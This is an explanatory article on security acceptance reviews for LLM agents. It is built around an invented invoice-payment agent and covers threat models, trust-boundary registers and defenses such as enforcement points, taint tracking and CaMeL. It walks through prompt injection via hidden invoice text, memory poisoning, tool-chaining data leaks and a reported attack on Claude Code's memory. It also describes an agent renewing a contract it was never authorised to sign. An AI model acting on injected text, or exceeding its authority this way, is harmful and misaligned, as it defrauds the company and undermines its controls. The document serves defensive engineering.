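# Security acceptance criteria for releasing LLM agent systems

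## What does a security acceptance review decide?

A security acceptance review decides whether an LLM agent system is secure enough to go into production, where it handles live data and real money. In such a system, a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. Companies use these systems, or agents for short, to answer customers, repair code and process payments. The reviewers examine one system, in one configuration, for one task, and either approve its release or block it until somebody changes the system.

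A security acceptance review can establish which unauthorised effects the rest of the system prevents when the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, and how much harm remains possible after every enforced control has worked (the blast radius). This is narrower than establishing that the agent is safe, because no review can rule out either kind of failure. Someone must then decide whether to accept the harm that remains possible.

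### How an agent works

In an invented example used throughout, a manufacturing company wants an agent to pay suppliers for goods the company has ordered and received. The agent has four tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, consisting of executable code and a description that the model reads.

- The mailbox tool reads invoices that arrive by email. It cannot send anything.
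- The supplier lookup returns a supplier's record, including the bank account. It runs on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.
- The procurement query asks a second agent, which belongs to the purchasing department, whether the goods arrived.
- The payment tool asks the company's payment service to transfer money.

The company also sets limits. The agent may pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice by itself, and a person in accounts payable must approve anything above that. Every payment needs an open purchase order and must go to the bank account on the supplier's record. The agent may not edit supplier records, create purchase orders or enter into contracts. The review must determine whether anything enforces these limits.

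The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. Suppose an invoice for 3,200 euros arrives from a supplier of pipe fittings. The work then goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will read: the company's instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the new email.
2. The model produces a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the supplier lookup and the supplier's name. This is a proposed tool call.
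3. The harness parses the proposal and runs the tool's code.
4. The harness adds the result, here the supplier's record, to the context and calls the model again.

The cycle repeats for the question to the procurement agent and again for the payment, until the model produces a closing message with no tool call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same loop, in which the agent may fetch data and tools for the model many times within one request and each result changes the model's next input.

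The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as calls to the bank. Ordinary code can therefore check a proposed call before it runs and refuse it. A point where code does this is called an enforcement point, and most of what a reviewer can verify with confidence happens there.

### Prompt injection

Everything in the context reaches the model as text, including the company's instructions and the supplier's email. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the labels weight, but the model still has to infer what to do from the words themselves, some of which an outsider wrote.

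Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker tries to change what the agent does by placing text in material that the model reads. In the invoice example, the attacker needs only the mailbox's address. An attached invoice might state, in white text on a white page, that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment should go to a new account. If the model treats that text as a correction to its task, it will propose a payment to the attacker, and the proposal will look like any other. Security writers call this form indirect because the text arrives in something the agent fetched. In the direct form, the person talking to the agent types the hostile instruction. Results from the supplier lookup and replies from the procurement agent are also indirect routes, since they enter the same context.

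Invoice fraud by email is much older than language models, and human clerks fall for it too. Agents change its scale, since an attacker can send many variants at almost no cost and an agent will read every one.

The threat is no longer speculative. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the EchoLeak attack, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data, as an example of the first risk on its list. OWASP is a volunteer organisation that catalogues common software flaws. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that OWASP's separate 2026 list for LLM applications again puts prompt injection first, with excessive agency (roughly, more power to act than the job needs) third. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Rankings like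 these don't include rates, so the manufacturing company cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent would fail.

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, advises teams to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can reach and do. A reviewer who adopts that assumption asks what happens after the model proposes a fraudulent payment, rather than whether it would ever propose one.

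### Valid credentials and missing authority

The payment service's credential check would not stop the fraudulent payment. A credential, such as a key or an access token, shows that the caller may use the service, and the harness attaches the agent's valid credential to whatever call it runs. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes this failure among its scenarios. In that scenario, a prompt injection causes an invoice agent with broad write access to financial systems to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account.

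An agent can use its access to do something it has no authority to do, even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers published in August, describes an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the subscription, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor may be permitted and the amount within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do. OpenAI says an employee would recognise the new commitment and escalate it, while conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may instead reason that renewal helps with its task and pay for it.

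One can run this case through a published control. CoSAI prints a sample rule for a payment service, which allows a payment when five conditions hold:

- the caller has the role of invoice agent;
- the person it acts for is an accounts-payable analyst;
- the amount is at most 5,000;
- the supplier is on the approved list;
- a risk score is below 70.

If the subscription costs 600 euros and the vendor is an approved supplier, the rule allows the renewal unless the risk score happens to catch it. CoSAI offers the rule as an illustration, and its invoice agent does compare invoices with purchase orders, but the rule does not require the agent to do so. CoSAI also suggests that a token could carry a statement of intent, such as "process invoice". That helps only if something other than the model sets the statement, because an agent that treats renewal as part of invoice processing would also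 describe it as "process invoice".

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. ("Super intelligence" is now US federal agencies' term for AI, under an executive order of September 2026.) The renewal fits this definition, but the payment to the fraudster does not. An investigator needs to know which kind of failure occurred. The difference matters less for acceptance, because a payment service that itself requires an open purchase order and the account on the supplier's record will reject both payments, whatever led the model to propose them.

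### What an acceptance criterion contains

An acceptance criterion is a requirement in four parts: a claim about the system, a test that could show the claim to be false, the evidence that the team must keep, and an owner who is accountable for it. Many security documents supply only a claim, often one that no observation could contradict. A common example is "The agent uses least privilege." Least privilege means that each component has only the access it needs, but the claim doesn't specify which access that is or what a tester would have to observe to reject it.

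| Part | Weak criterion | Testable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent uses least privilege. | The payment service refuses any payment that lacks an open purchase order, exceeds the order, or goes to an account other than the one on the supplier's record. |
| Test | A reviewer reads the design document. | A tester sends requests straight to a test copy of the service, using the agent's test credential: no order, a closed order, an excessive amount, a changed account, the subscription renewal. The service must refuse all five. It must accept a sixth, correct request. |
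| Evidence | A paragraph in the design document. | The six requests and replies, the ledger before and after, and the versions of the service and its settings. |
| Owner | "The security team" | The manager of the payment service, by name. |

The tester deliberately leaves the model out. If the tester emailed a fraudulent invoice and no payment followed, the model might have noticed the fraud that time, and the payment service might still accept the next fraudulent payment. OpenAI also distinguishes an attempted action from a completed effect, and advises teams to show that a control works at the boundary where the effect would occur. The sixth request is there to catch a service that refuses everything because it is switched off.

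A pass covers only the six paths through the code that the six requests exercise, and an untested path may behave differently. The test also cannot reveal another route to the money, such as a forgotten tool with its own bank access. It does not check whether the goods arrived, and the company relies on the procurement agent's answer for that.

A more basic objection is that nobody can write such claims for agents at all. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to establish least privilege when the actions an agent will need "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is a serious problem for an agent with an open-ended job, such as a general research assistant with a web browser, but less so for the invoice agent. Nobody can predict the order in which the model will use its tools or how it will interpret an odd invoice, but the company can still list the effects it will allow, and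 the criterion above restricts only effects. If a team cannot write that list, the agent may not be ready for release.

### Model evaluation, certification and monitoring

A model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of tasks or attacks, often in a harness that the evaluator built. If a model resists 99 out of 100 injected instructions, the company has some idea of how often a bad request will reach its payment service, but no idea what the service will do with it. The same model may drive one agent that drafts letters and another that moves money. OpenAI points out that a harness does not by itself isolate anything, because isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. Model evaluations matter more where no enforcement point is available. If the agent also summarised supplier disputes for a manager, ordinary code could hardly tell a fair summary from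 a slanted one, so the reviewer would have to rely on the model's measured reliability.

An auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, examines the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for governing its use of AI. A company can have all of these in order and still release an agent whose payment service checks only a credential. Certification may make it more likely that somebody ran the right tests, but it does not replace the test results.

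Monitoring begins once the agent is at work. It can catch problems that reviewers missed or that later changes introduced, but an alert may come after the money is gone. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and most of them concern detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also call for organisations to carry out a structured risk assessment before deployment and to deploy only when their leadership is satisfied. A release review can also test the means of intervention in advance. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not halt work already under way, so the test has to cover both ending tasks and revoking credentials.

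### Published guidance

Several organisations' documents on agent security differ in how fully they specify acceptance criteria. OpenAI's guide gives five principles, a seven-point checklist and a table of what to validate for each of eight kinds of failure. For prompt injection, OpenAI recommends validating that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions. This is a sound claim to start from, but OpenAI does not specify a number of attempts or a pass mark.

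NIST has so far published questions and principles. Booth and colleagues asked industry for comments in a concept paper, and in October Booth (2026) set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. A practice guide with worked implementations is still to come, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. CoSAI's paper goes further into engineering. It sets out design requirements, graded MUST and SHOULD, and applies them to an invoice agent much like the one here, but readers have to devise the tests themselves.

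OWASP's two Top 10 documents list risks. They help a team notice what it has forgotten, but a team cannot pass or fail them. The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over in 2026, covers enforcement while an agent runs. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* is the nearest thing to a set of ready-made tests. It contains 191 requirements at three levels of rigour, and OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. A companion wiki lists audit steps and the evidence to collect for each requirement.

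An auditor can check the requirement "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule," but a company that replaces its keys once every ten years would pass if it had put that schedule in writing. The team has to add the rotation interval that its own risk calls for and name the person accountable when a rotation fails.

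## What belongs in the threat model and the register of trust boundaries?

A team can write acceptance criteria only for the routes to harm it has noticed. A threat model is a structured record of those routes, covering what could go wrong, who might cause it, and what would limit the damage. Reviewers work mostly from one part of the threat model, the register of trust boundaries. The register has an entry for each trust boundary, which is a point where data or authority passes between parts of a system that are not equally trusted.

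### From an inventory to paths

The work starts with an inventory. For the invoice agent it has six headings.

- Assets: the company's money, the suppliers' bank details, the correspondence in the mailbox and the accuracy of the ledger.
- Principals, meaning the people, organisations or systems on whose authority the agent acts: the accounts-payable department and, above 5,000 euros, the person who approves.
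- Inputs: emails and attachments, supplier records, replies from the procurement agent, tool descriptions and the company's own instructions.
- Tools: the agent's four tools.
- Credentials: one for each service behind those tools and one for the model provider.
- Destinations: bank accounts, the procurement agent and the model provider, which receives the whole context.

The team then asks who could write each input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five classes of attacker, and the invoice agent could meet all of them. An outsider may write to the agent directly. A content provider plants text for the agent to find, as a fraudster does with an invoice. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component, such as the code for the supplier lookup. An insider misuses legitimate access to settings or records. A compromised service, perhaps the procurement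 agent, sends hostile replies through a channel the company relies on.

The team traces each input to the effects it could cause and names an independent control that limits them. For example, a hostile invoice enters the model's context through the mailbox tool and influences a proposed payment, which the harness sends to the payment service. The service then checks the bank account against the supplier's record. This check is independent because it works even if the invoice has completely misled the model. A company instruction telling the model to ignore changes of bank account is not independent, because it relies on the model to follow it.

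OpenAI traces an attack path for a coding agent that has to fix a bug. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may obey and propose both changes, but the repository's rules block them, so the attack wastes some time but doesn't affect production.

Dehghantanha also proposes measuring exposure by the smallest number of steps between any untrusted input and any privileged action. This helps a team find short paths, but by default every step counts the same, so a long path where no component refuses a request scores as safer than a short path that includes a strict payment service.

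A control must also receive the action in a form that a rule can use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a browser agent produces clicks and keystrokes, and that writing policies about those makes no sense. The web requests that result from the clicks carry more meaning. The invoice agent's payment tool sends an amount, an order number and an account, all of which the payment service can check. If the company had let the agent operate the bank's website instead, the team would have had to find another place for the check.

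### Blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI offers two measures for comparing deployments in addition to the blast radius, which is the harm that remains possible under the enforced controls. The reachable surface covers which data and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or control independent of it has to make a further decision.

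The maximum completed effect can be larger than the limit on a single payment. Suppose the payment service checks the order and the account, and holds every payment above 5,000 euros for approval. Smaller payments go through without anyone approving them, and so do payments of exactly 5,000 euros. If 40 orders of at least 5,000 euros each are open, a misled agent can pay 5,000 euros against every one of them before the goods arrive. The total is 200,000 euros, and no payment breaks a rule that the service enforces. A daily limit of 20,000 euros in the payment service would stop the agent after the fourth payment.

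The blast radius is wider because it includes harm that a later decision fails to stop. For example, a clerk who relies on the agent's misleading summary may approve a payment of 30,000 euros. The blast radius also includes disclosure. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it is sent. This approval limits what the agent sends, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or block other routes by which the data might leave.

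### The trusted computing base

Every control depends on other components working correctly. NIST's glossary defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a system, the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the policy depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

Dehghantanha's survey includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in the trusted base. Yet the survey also calls the model an untrusted code generator and assumes that it may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

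The two positions are compatible, since a company can protect a model's file from tampering and still distrust what the model produces from a hostile email. They fit less well with the survey's definition, which puts a component in the base if its compromise undermines the system's security. Suppose an attacker replaced the invoice agent's weights. The new model could propose any payment, but the design already assumes the model might do that, and the payment service would refuse the same payments as before. So the weights are outside the base for the claim about orders and accounts.

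A team can decide what belongs in the trusted base for each claim by checking whether the claim would still hold if an attacker had written the component. For the claim about orders and accounts, the base includes the payment service and its settings, the order and supplier records, and the people who can edit those records. Even the harness falls outside it. The company also wants the agent to pay only for goods that have arrived. No code checks the delivery, so this claim depends on the invoice agent's model querying the procurement agent and acting on the reply, and on the procurement agent's model replying correctly. For this claim, Dehghantanha is right to include weights and system prompts in the base. The company can accept that, or it can make the payment service check the warehouse's delivery records.

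Several recent designs exclude the model from the components they trust. *Tether* (2026), which enforces policies on agents that run terminal commands, assumes that an attacker can make the model issue any command. It trusts components including the operating system's kernel, a network proxy and the layer that traces system calls. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also excludes summarisers and classifiers, because an attacker may influence their output. *Kairos* (2026) treats the whole agent as potentially hostile, but leaves the channel to the model provider unchecked and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. So a company can decide not to trust the model with payments and still depend on the model's provider to keep data confidential.

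People can belong to the base too. *Agent libOS* (2026) includes the human operator whenever the system accepts the operator's approval. For the invoice agent, this person is the clerk who approves large payments.

*AgentKernel* (2026) has two classifiers built on language models inside its trusted base, and lists this as a limitation. This is a problem because, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, if a monitor correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. For example, if each fraudulent invoice independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the monitor, somebody who sends 100 of them has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

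### The boundary register

Each entry has an identifier, the two sides of the boundary, what crosses between them, the assumed attacker, the enforcement point, an owner, a test and its latest result. Five entries for the invoice agent might read as follows, with names in place of the job titles.

| Identifier | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides | Outside senders and the agent | Supplier-lookup server and the agent | Procurement agent and the invoice agent | Harness and payment service | An earlier task and a later one |
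| What crosses | Emails and attached invoices | Supplier's name; record with bank account | Order number; answer on delivery | Amount, order number, account, credential | Notes about suppliers |
| Assumed attacker | Anyone who knows the address | Someone who controls the server's replies | Someone who misleads or impersonates the procurement agent | Someone who dictates the model's output | The sender of an earlier invoice |
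| Enforcement point | None for the text; B4 limits payments | Payment service, which reads the account from the supplier database itself | None | Payment service | Memory store, which accepts only invoice format and language |
| Owner | Mail systems manager | Supplier data manager | Head of accounts payable | Payment service manager | Lead developer of the agent |
| Test | Email an invoice with a new account; no money may go there | Return a false account; the service must refuse payment to it | Return a false "delivered"; no payment may follow | Send five forbidden requests and one correct one directly | Plant a false change of bank, then run a new task |
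| Last result | Passed, 17 November | Passed, 17 November | Failed, 18 November | Passed, 16 November | Not run |

The team should leave the word "None" in B1 and B3 rather than replace it with "the model's instructions". The gap in B1 is tolerable because a later boundary limits what a hostile email can do to payments. B3 has no such limit, so the company would pay a genuine supplier's account for goods that never came. Either somebody adds a check or a named person accepts that loss. The next two sections cover how the harness should check text from models and tools, and when an agent may rely on another agent's message.

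### Why tools need reviewing together

Suppose the company later adds a fifth tool that lets the agent email suppliers about unclear invoices. Reviewed alone, this tool seems harmless, and the supplier lookup only reads data. Together, they let an attacker obtain other suppliers' bank details by sending an invoice with instructions to "confirm" those details by email, even though neither tool exceeds its permissions. OpenAI gives this pairing of sensitive reading and external sending as its main example of why capabilities need review in combination. It also warns that a command shell paired with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

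OWASP's threat catalogue, *Agentic AI* (2025), makes the same point about chains: an agent may retrieve data through one tool and disclose it through another, even if each tool enforces its own restrictions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts harm from a series of authorised actions among the properties that distinguish agents from a model that only answers questions.

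Testing every pair of tools soon becomes laborious, since four tools make six pairs and twenty make 190, not counting longer chains. It is quicker to label each tool by what it does (reads private data, takes in outside text, sends something out, changes a record) and look for paths from private data to any tool that sends something out. This also reveals ways for data to leave that nobody had noticed. For example, if the payment tool accepts a free-text reference, the agent can write one supplier's bank details into a payment to another. The payment service can prevent this by generating the reference itself from the invoice number.

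For the email tool, the company could allow only fixed templates, sent only to the address on the supplier's record. To test this, a tester would put an invented account number into one supplier's record, send invoices that ask for it under various pretexts, and search everything that leaves the system for that number. Finding nothing would rule out leaks only for the pretexts tried and the encodings searched for. No control on the agent's side can stop a legitimate recipient from passing data on, a limit that *Agent libOS* states for its own design.

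### Memory between tasks

Memory lets two actions combine even when they happen weeks apart. Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on each supplier so that it does not have to work out the invoice layout again every month. In an attack called memory poisoning, a hostile invoice in March could leave the note "bank change already verified", which the agent would read in April as its own earlier finding.

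*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, describes a similar case. An assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because the assistant has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the verification, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. Because poisoned memory can mislead the human approver as well as the agent, the company should not show the agent's notes as evidence on an approval screen.

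Anyone who treats the system prompt as trusted has to check what can write to it, as an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the attack, which Cisco's researchers carried out. A developer copied a repository, the agent noticed missing packages and suggested installing them, and the developer agreed. The malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that can affect every interaction. Through memory, it also influenced the system prompt. Its effects lasted across sessions, projects and restarts. Anthropic closed the path that Cisco had found by removing user memories from the system prompt.

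Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries and succeeded in planting entries in an agent's memory in 98.2 per cent of attempts. That figure does not show how often harmful actions followed. Among 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026, Chu also found no benchmark that tests attacks building up across sessions. A team therefore has to write its own delayed test, which plants the text in one task, runs some ordinary tasks, starts again with a fresh context, and then inspects both the memory store and the next proposed payment.

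The memory store in B5 accepts only two kinds of fact and has no field for a bank account or an approval, so it can't hold most poisoned notes. An agent that needs less restricted notes can label each one with its origin. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, assumes that the attacker may control the content of untrusted entries but not their labels. It also requires the system to reliably distinguish what the user typed from what the user pasted or a tool returned. If the model assigned the labels, text in a malicious invoice could mislead it into assigning the wrong ones.

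### What STRIDE catches and misses

Many security teams already use STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw the system's processes, stores, data flows and outside parties, and ask which of the six threats could affect each. For the invoice agent, this yields good questions, such as whether someone could pose as the procurement agent, alter a supplier record on its way to the harness, deny having approved a payment, or flood the mailbox.

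An invoice with hidden instructions is harder to classify under STRIDE. A real but dishonest supplier may have sent it, nobody altered it on the way, and the agent proposes the payment under its own valid credential. An analyst can stretch "tampering" or "elevation of privilege" to cover the case, but none of the six categories would lead the analyst to consider that a component working correctly might take on a different task because of something it read.

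A study of one system suggests that analysts find the threats that a method's catalogue reminds them to look for. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. They identified no prompt injection threats with the STRIDE-based method, but found them in all four of the processes examined with each of the other two. With none of the methods did they find threats in five of the nine applicable categories of OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications, including supply-chain vulnerabilities and excessive agency. The study cannot be used to rank the methods, because it covered only one system and the researchers themselves matched threats to categories.

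*ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with a category for AI-specific threats. A team that wants to keep its existing method can instead ask, for each model in the diagram, what happens if an attacker controls its output.

Lists of known failures serve as a further check. OpenAI describes its eight classes of failure as illustrative. They only partly overlap with the ten risks that Sotiropoulos and colleagues present for OWASP, so the pairing below is approximate.

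| OpenAI class | Nearest OWASP risk | Question for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack | Can text in an invoice change who gets the money? |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Tool Misuse | Can permitted tools together renew a contract? |
| Identity and delegation abuse | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Can another program use the payment credential? |
| Supply-chain compromise | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Can an update change what the supplier lookup does? |
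| Context and memory poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning | Can March's invoice affect April's payment? |
| Sensitive-data disclosure | No separate entry | Can one supplier's details reach another? |
| Runaway or cascading execution | Cascading Failures | Can the agent pay 40 orders in a minute? |
| Control and audit tampering | No separate entry | Can the agent alter its own logs? |
| No separate class | Unexpected Code Execution | Does anything run code from an attachment? |
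| No separate class | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Can someone forge a reply about delivery? |
| No separate class | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Can a confident summary win a clerk's approval? |
| No separate class | Rogue Agents | Do the limits hold if the agent departs from its task with no attacker involved? |

The lists differ partly because OWASP sorts this kind of risk by cause and OpenAI sorts it by effect. OWASP files the EchoLeak data theft under goal hijacking, while OpenAI has a class for data disclosure. A team should use both lists, but only after it has traced the paths in its own system. If it starts from the lists, it may end up with twelve answers and still have no entry for the payment reference field.

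### Keeping the register current

Registers go stale, which is a fair objection to relying on them. Someone connects a new tool in a hurry, nobody updates the register, and six months later reviewers are approving the system based on an outdated description. Asking people to be more diligent has rarely solved this.

A better approach is to make the register part of the configuration. The company generates the list of permitted network destinations and tools from it, and an enforcement point refuses everything else. An undeclared connection then does not work until someone declares it. OpenAI recommends a similar design, in which a registry and gateway keep unknown tools out of production even if the agent can discover them, and newly exposed actions are blocked until their owner has reviewed them. To test the control, a tester tries an undeclared address and an undeclared tool from the agent's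 own execution environment. Both attempts must fail and leave a log entry, and a declared connection must still work.

Failing closed means that a forgotten entry may hold up a day's payments, and staff under pressure may declare "all addresses" to get payments moving again. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed alternatives. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers at one company, who asked for templates, clear ownership and a link to their ticketing system. These can make it quicker to declare a connection than to evade the rule.

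The mechanism also cannot detect when the risk of a declared connection changes. If the purchasing department gives its agent access to the open web, B3 looks the same, but many more people can influence what crosses it. B3's owner has to learn of such a change from the purchasing department, and the release decision has to state which changes reopen the review.

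## How should the system handle text produced by models and tools?

The system should treat whatever a model writes as a proposal, and code outside the model should decide whether to run it. Careless handling of that text exposes familiar software flaws. Dehghantanha cites a count of 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code remotely. The system should also handle the text that tools return with care, because it influences the model's next proposal.

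### The checks before a tool runs

Suppose the 3,200-euro invoice for pipe fittings contains hidden text announcing a new bank account, and the model responds by proposing a payment with the correct amount and order number but the fraudster's account. An enforcement point then processes the proposal in six steps.

1. Parse. The code reads the text as one call to one tool. If the text is malformed or gives two amounts, the code refuses the call and does not guess which amount the model intended.
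2. Validate the schema, which lists the arguments a tool accepts and the form of each. The amount is a positive number, the order number has the right format and the account number has valid check digits, so the proposal passes.
3. Resolve names to real resources. The order number leads to one open order with one supplier. The proposal passes.
4. Check the task's scope. The task is to pay this invoice, the order belongs to it, and 3,200 euros is within both the order and the 5,000-euro limit. The proposal passes again.
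5. Check where each argument came from. The company lets the amount come from the invoice, but the account number must come from the supplier's record. This one came from an email, so the proposal fails.
6. Run or refuse. The code refuses the call, logs the rule that failed and reports the refusal to the model.

The code must resolve each name to a specific supplier before the scope check, because one spelling may fit two suppliers and checking the name as the model wrote it could approve the wrong one. The code should also pass on the values it has checked instead of the original text, which a second parser might read differently.

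The payment service would also refuse this payment, because it compares the account with the supplier's record. Origin checks matter more for arguments that have no such record, such as the body of an email. However, the payment service receives only the final values, so the harness, or a gateway between the harness and the tools, has to track origins. That puts the harness inside the trusted computing base for any claim about origins.

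Removing the argument is simpler where the tool allows it. If the payment tool took only an order number and an amount, and the service looked up the account, the model could not supply a wrong account.

### Tracking where data came from

When a model writes an account number, its output doesn't show which sentence in the context the number came from. The harness can look for an exact value in a structured result from an approved tool, but this doesn't work for summaries or for common values such as round amounts. The cautious alternative is to treat everything the model writes after reading an invoice as if it came from the invoice. Security engineers call such data tainted.

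*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) defines a label as a set *R* of people who may read the data and a trust level *t*. Combining data labelled (*R*₁, *t*₁) with data labelled (*R*₂, *t*₂) gives a result labelled (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)). Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy input. Suppose accounts payable may read two suppliers' records, and each supplier may read only its own. An email that draws on both records may then go to accounts payable but to neither supplier.

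Labels combined in this way can only become stricter. APPA keeps one label for the whole task, so once the agent has read an invoice, a payment tool that requires trusted input would refuse every later call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data cannot lift this refusal. In their system, an outside authority can instead approve the exact call, or registered code can convert the data into a safe form. The agent can also read the invoice in a disposable copy of its context, which returns only an answer in a fixed format, such as an amount and an order number. A misled copy can still return a false amount in the right format, so the payment service must compare the amount with the order.

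APPA also works out which label a call would produce before the call runs. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because checking only the current label would miss the confidential data the call is about to read. In the benchmark tests, agents under APPA completed 64.2 to 91 per cent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded episodes.

### Planning before reading

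CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts data from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

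For the invoice agent, the program might fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the order number and amount, look up the supplier's account, query the procurement agent about delivery, and pay if that agent reports that the order was delivered. Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because the privileged model never reads it. The hidden text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong amount, so CaMeL needs the tags and policies as well as the separation between models. A false report of delivery would also lead to payment, since the program already contains that branch.

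*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks shared among several agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The program must handle tool results that its author has not seen, so a team has to document the format of every result in advance. Success fell even though Peters-Gill and colleagues had documented these formats. The invoice agent suits the design better than most agents do, because its steps hardly vary. An agent looking for a software fault, by contrast, often has to read one file before it knows which to open next.

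On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of attempts without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it on each agent. Results varied widely by model. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as immunity, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model tested in large trials. Every attack that got past CaMeL did so where one agent passed untrusted data to another as an instruction, a problem the next section covers. Because the experiments ran without data policies, they support separating planning from reading but do not show how well origin rules would stop a false account number.

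Later designs do some of the checking before the program starts. CaMeLoT turns the program into a model of all its possible paths, and a model checker (software that searches such paths exhaustively) looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and tries again before any tool runs. One sample rule forbids sending money when either the recipient or the amount is tainted. The invoice agent could never pay anyone under that rule, because its amounts always come from invoices. The company would have to forbid only tainted recipients and leave checks on the amounts to the payment service. CaMeLoT also approximates loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

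Untrusted text can also reach the planner through tool descriptions. *SPA* (2026) explains that ACE avoids this by planning with imagined tools, derived from the request alone, and then matching them to real ones. If no real tool matches, the task stops. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a standard compiler to check what an agent's code may do, whereas CaMeL tracks data as the code runs.

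### PROVISO and authorisation consistency checking

Most of these designs need people to write rules about origins. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a controller to make the decision. In its example, which is close to the invoice agent's, the amount of a payment may come from the invoice, but the payee must come from the user. The controller receives the trusted material, the external material, the proposed action and an alternative, which can be a refusal or another complete attempt at the task. A small neural network, trained on labelled outcomes, estimates whether the proposed action or the alternative is better.

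Prompt injection attacks on PROVISO succeeded in 7 of 2,516 episodes (0.28 per cent) on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The agent completed 85 of 97 tasks without an attack and 85.41 per cent of tasks under attack. SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 86 of the 97 tasks without an attack, but 87 attacks succeeded against it.

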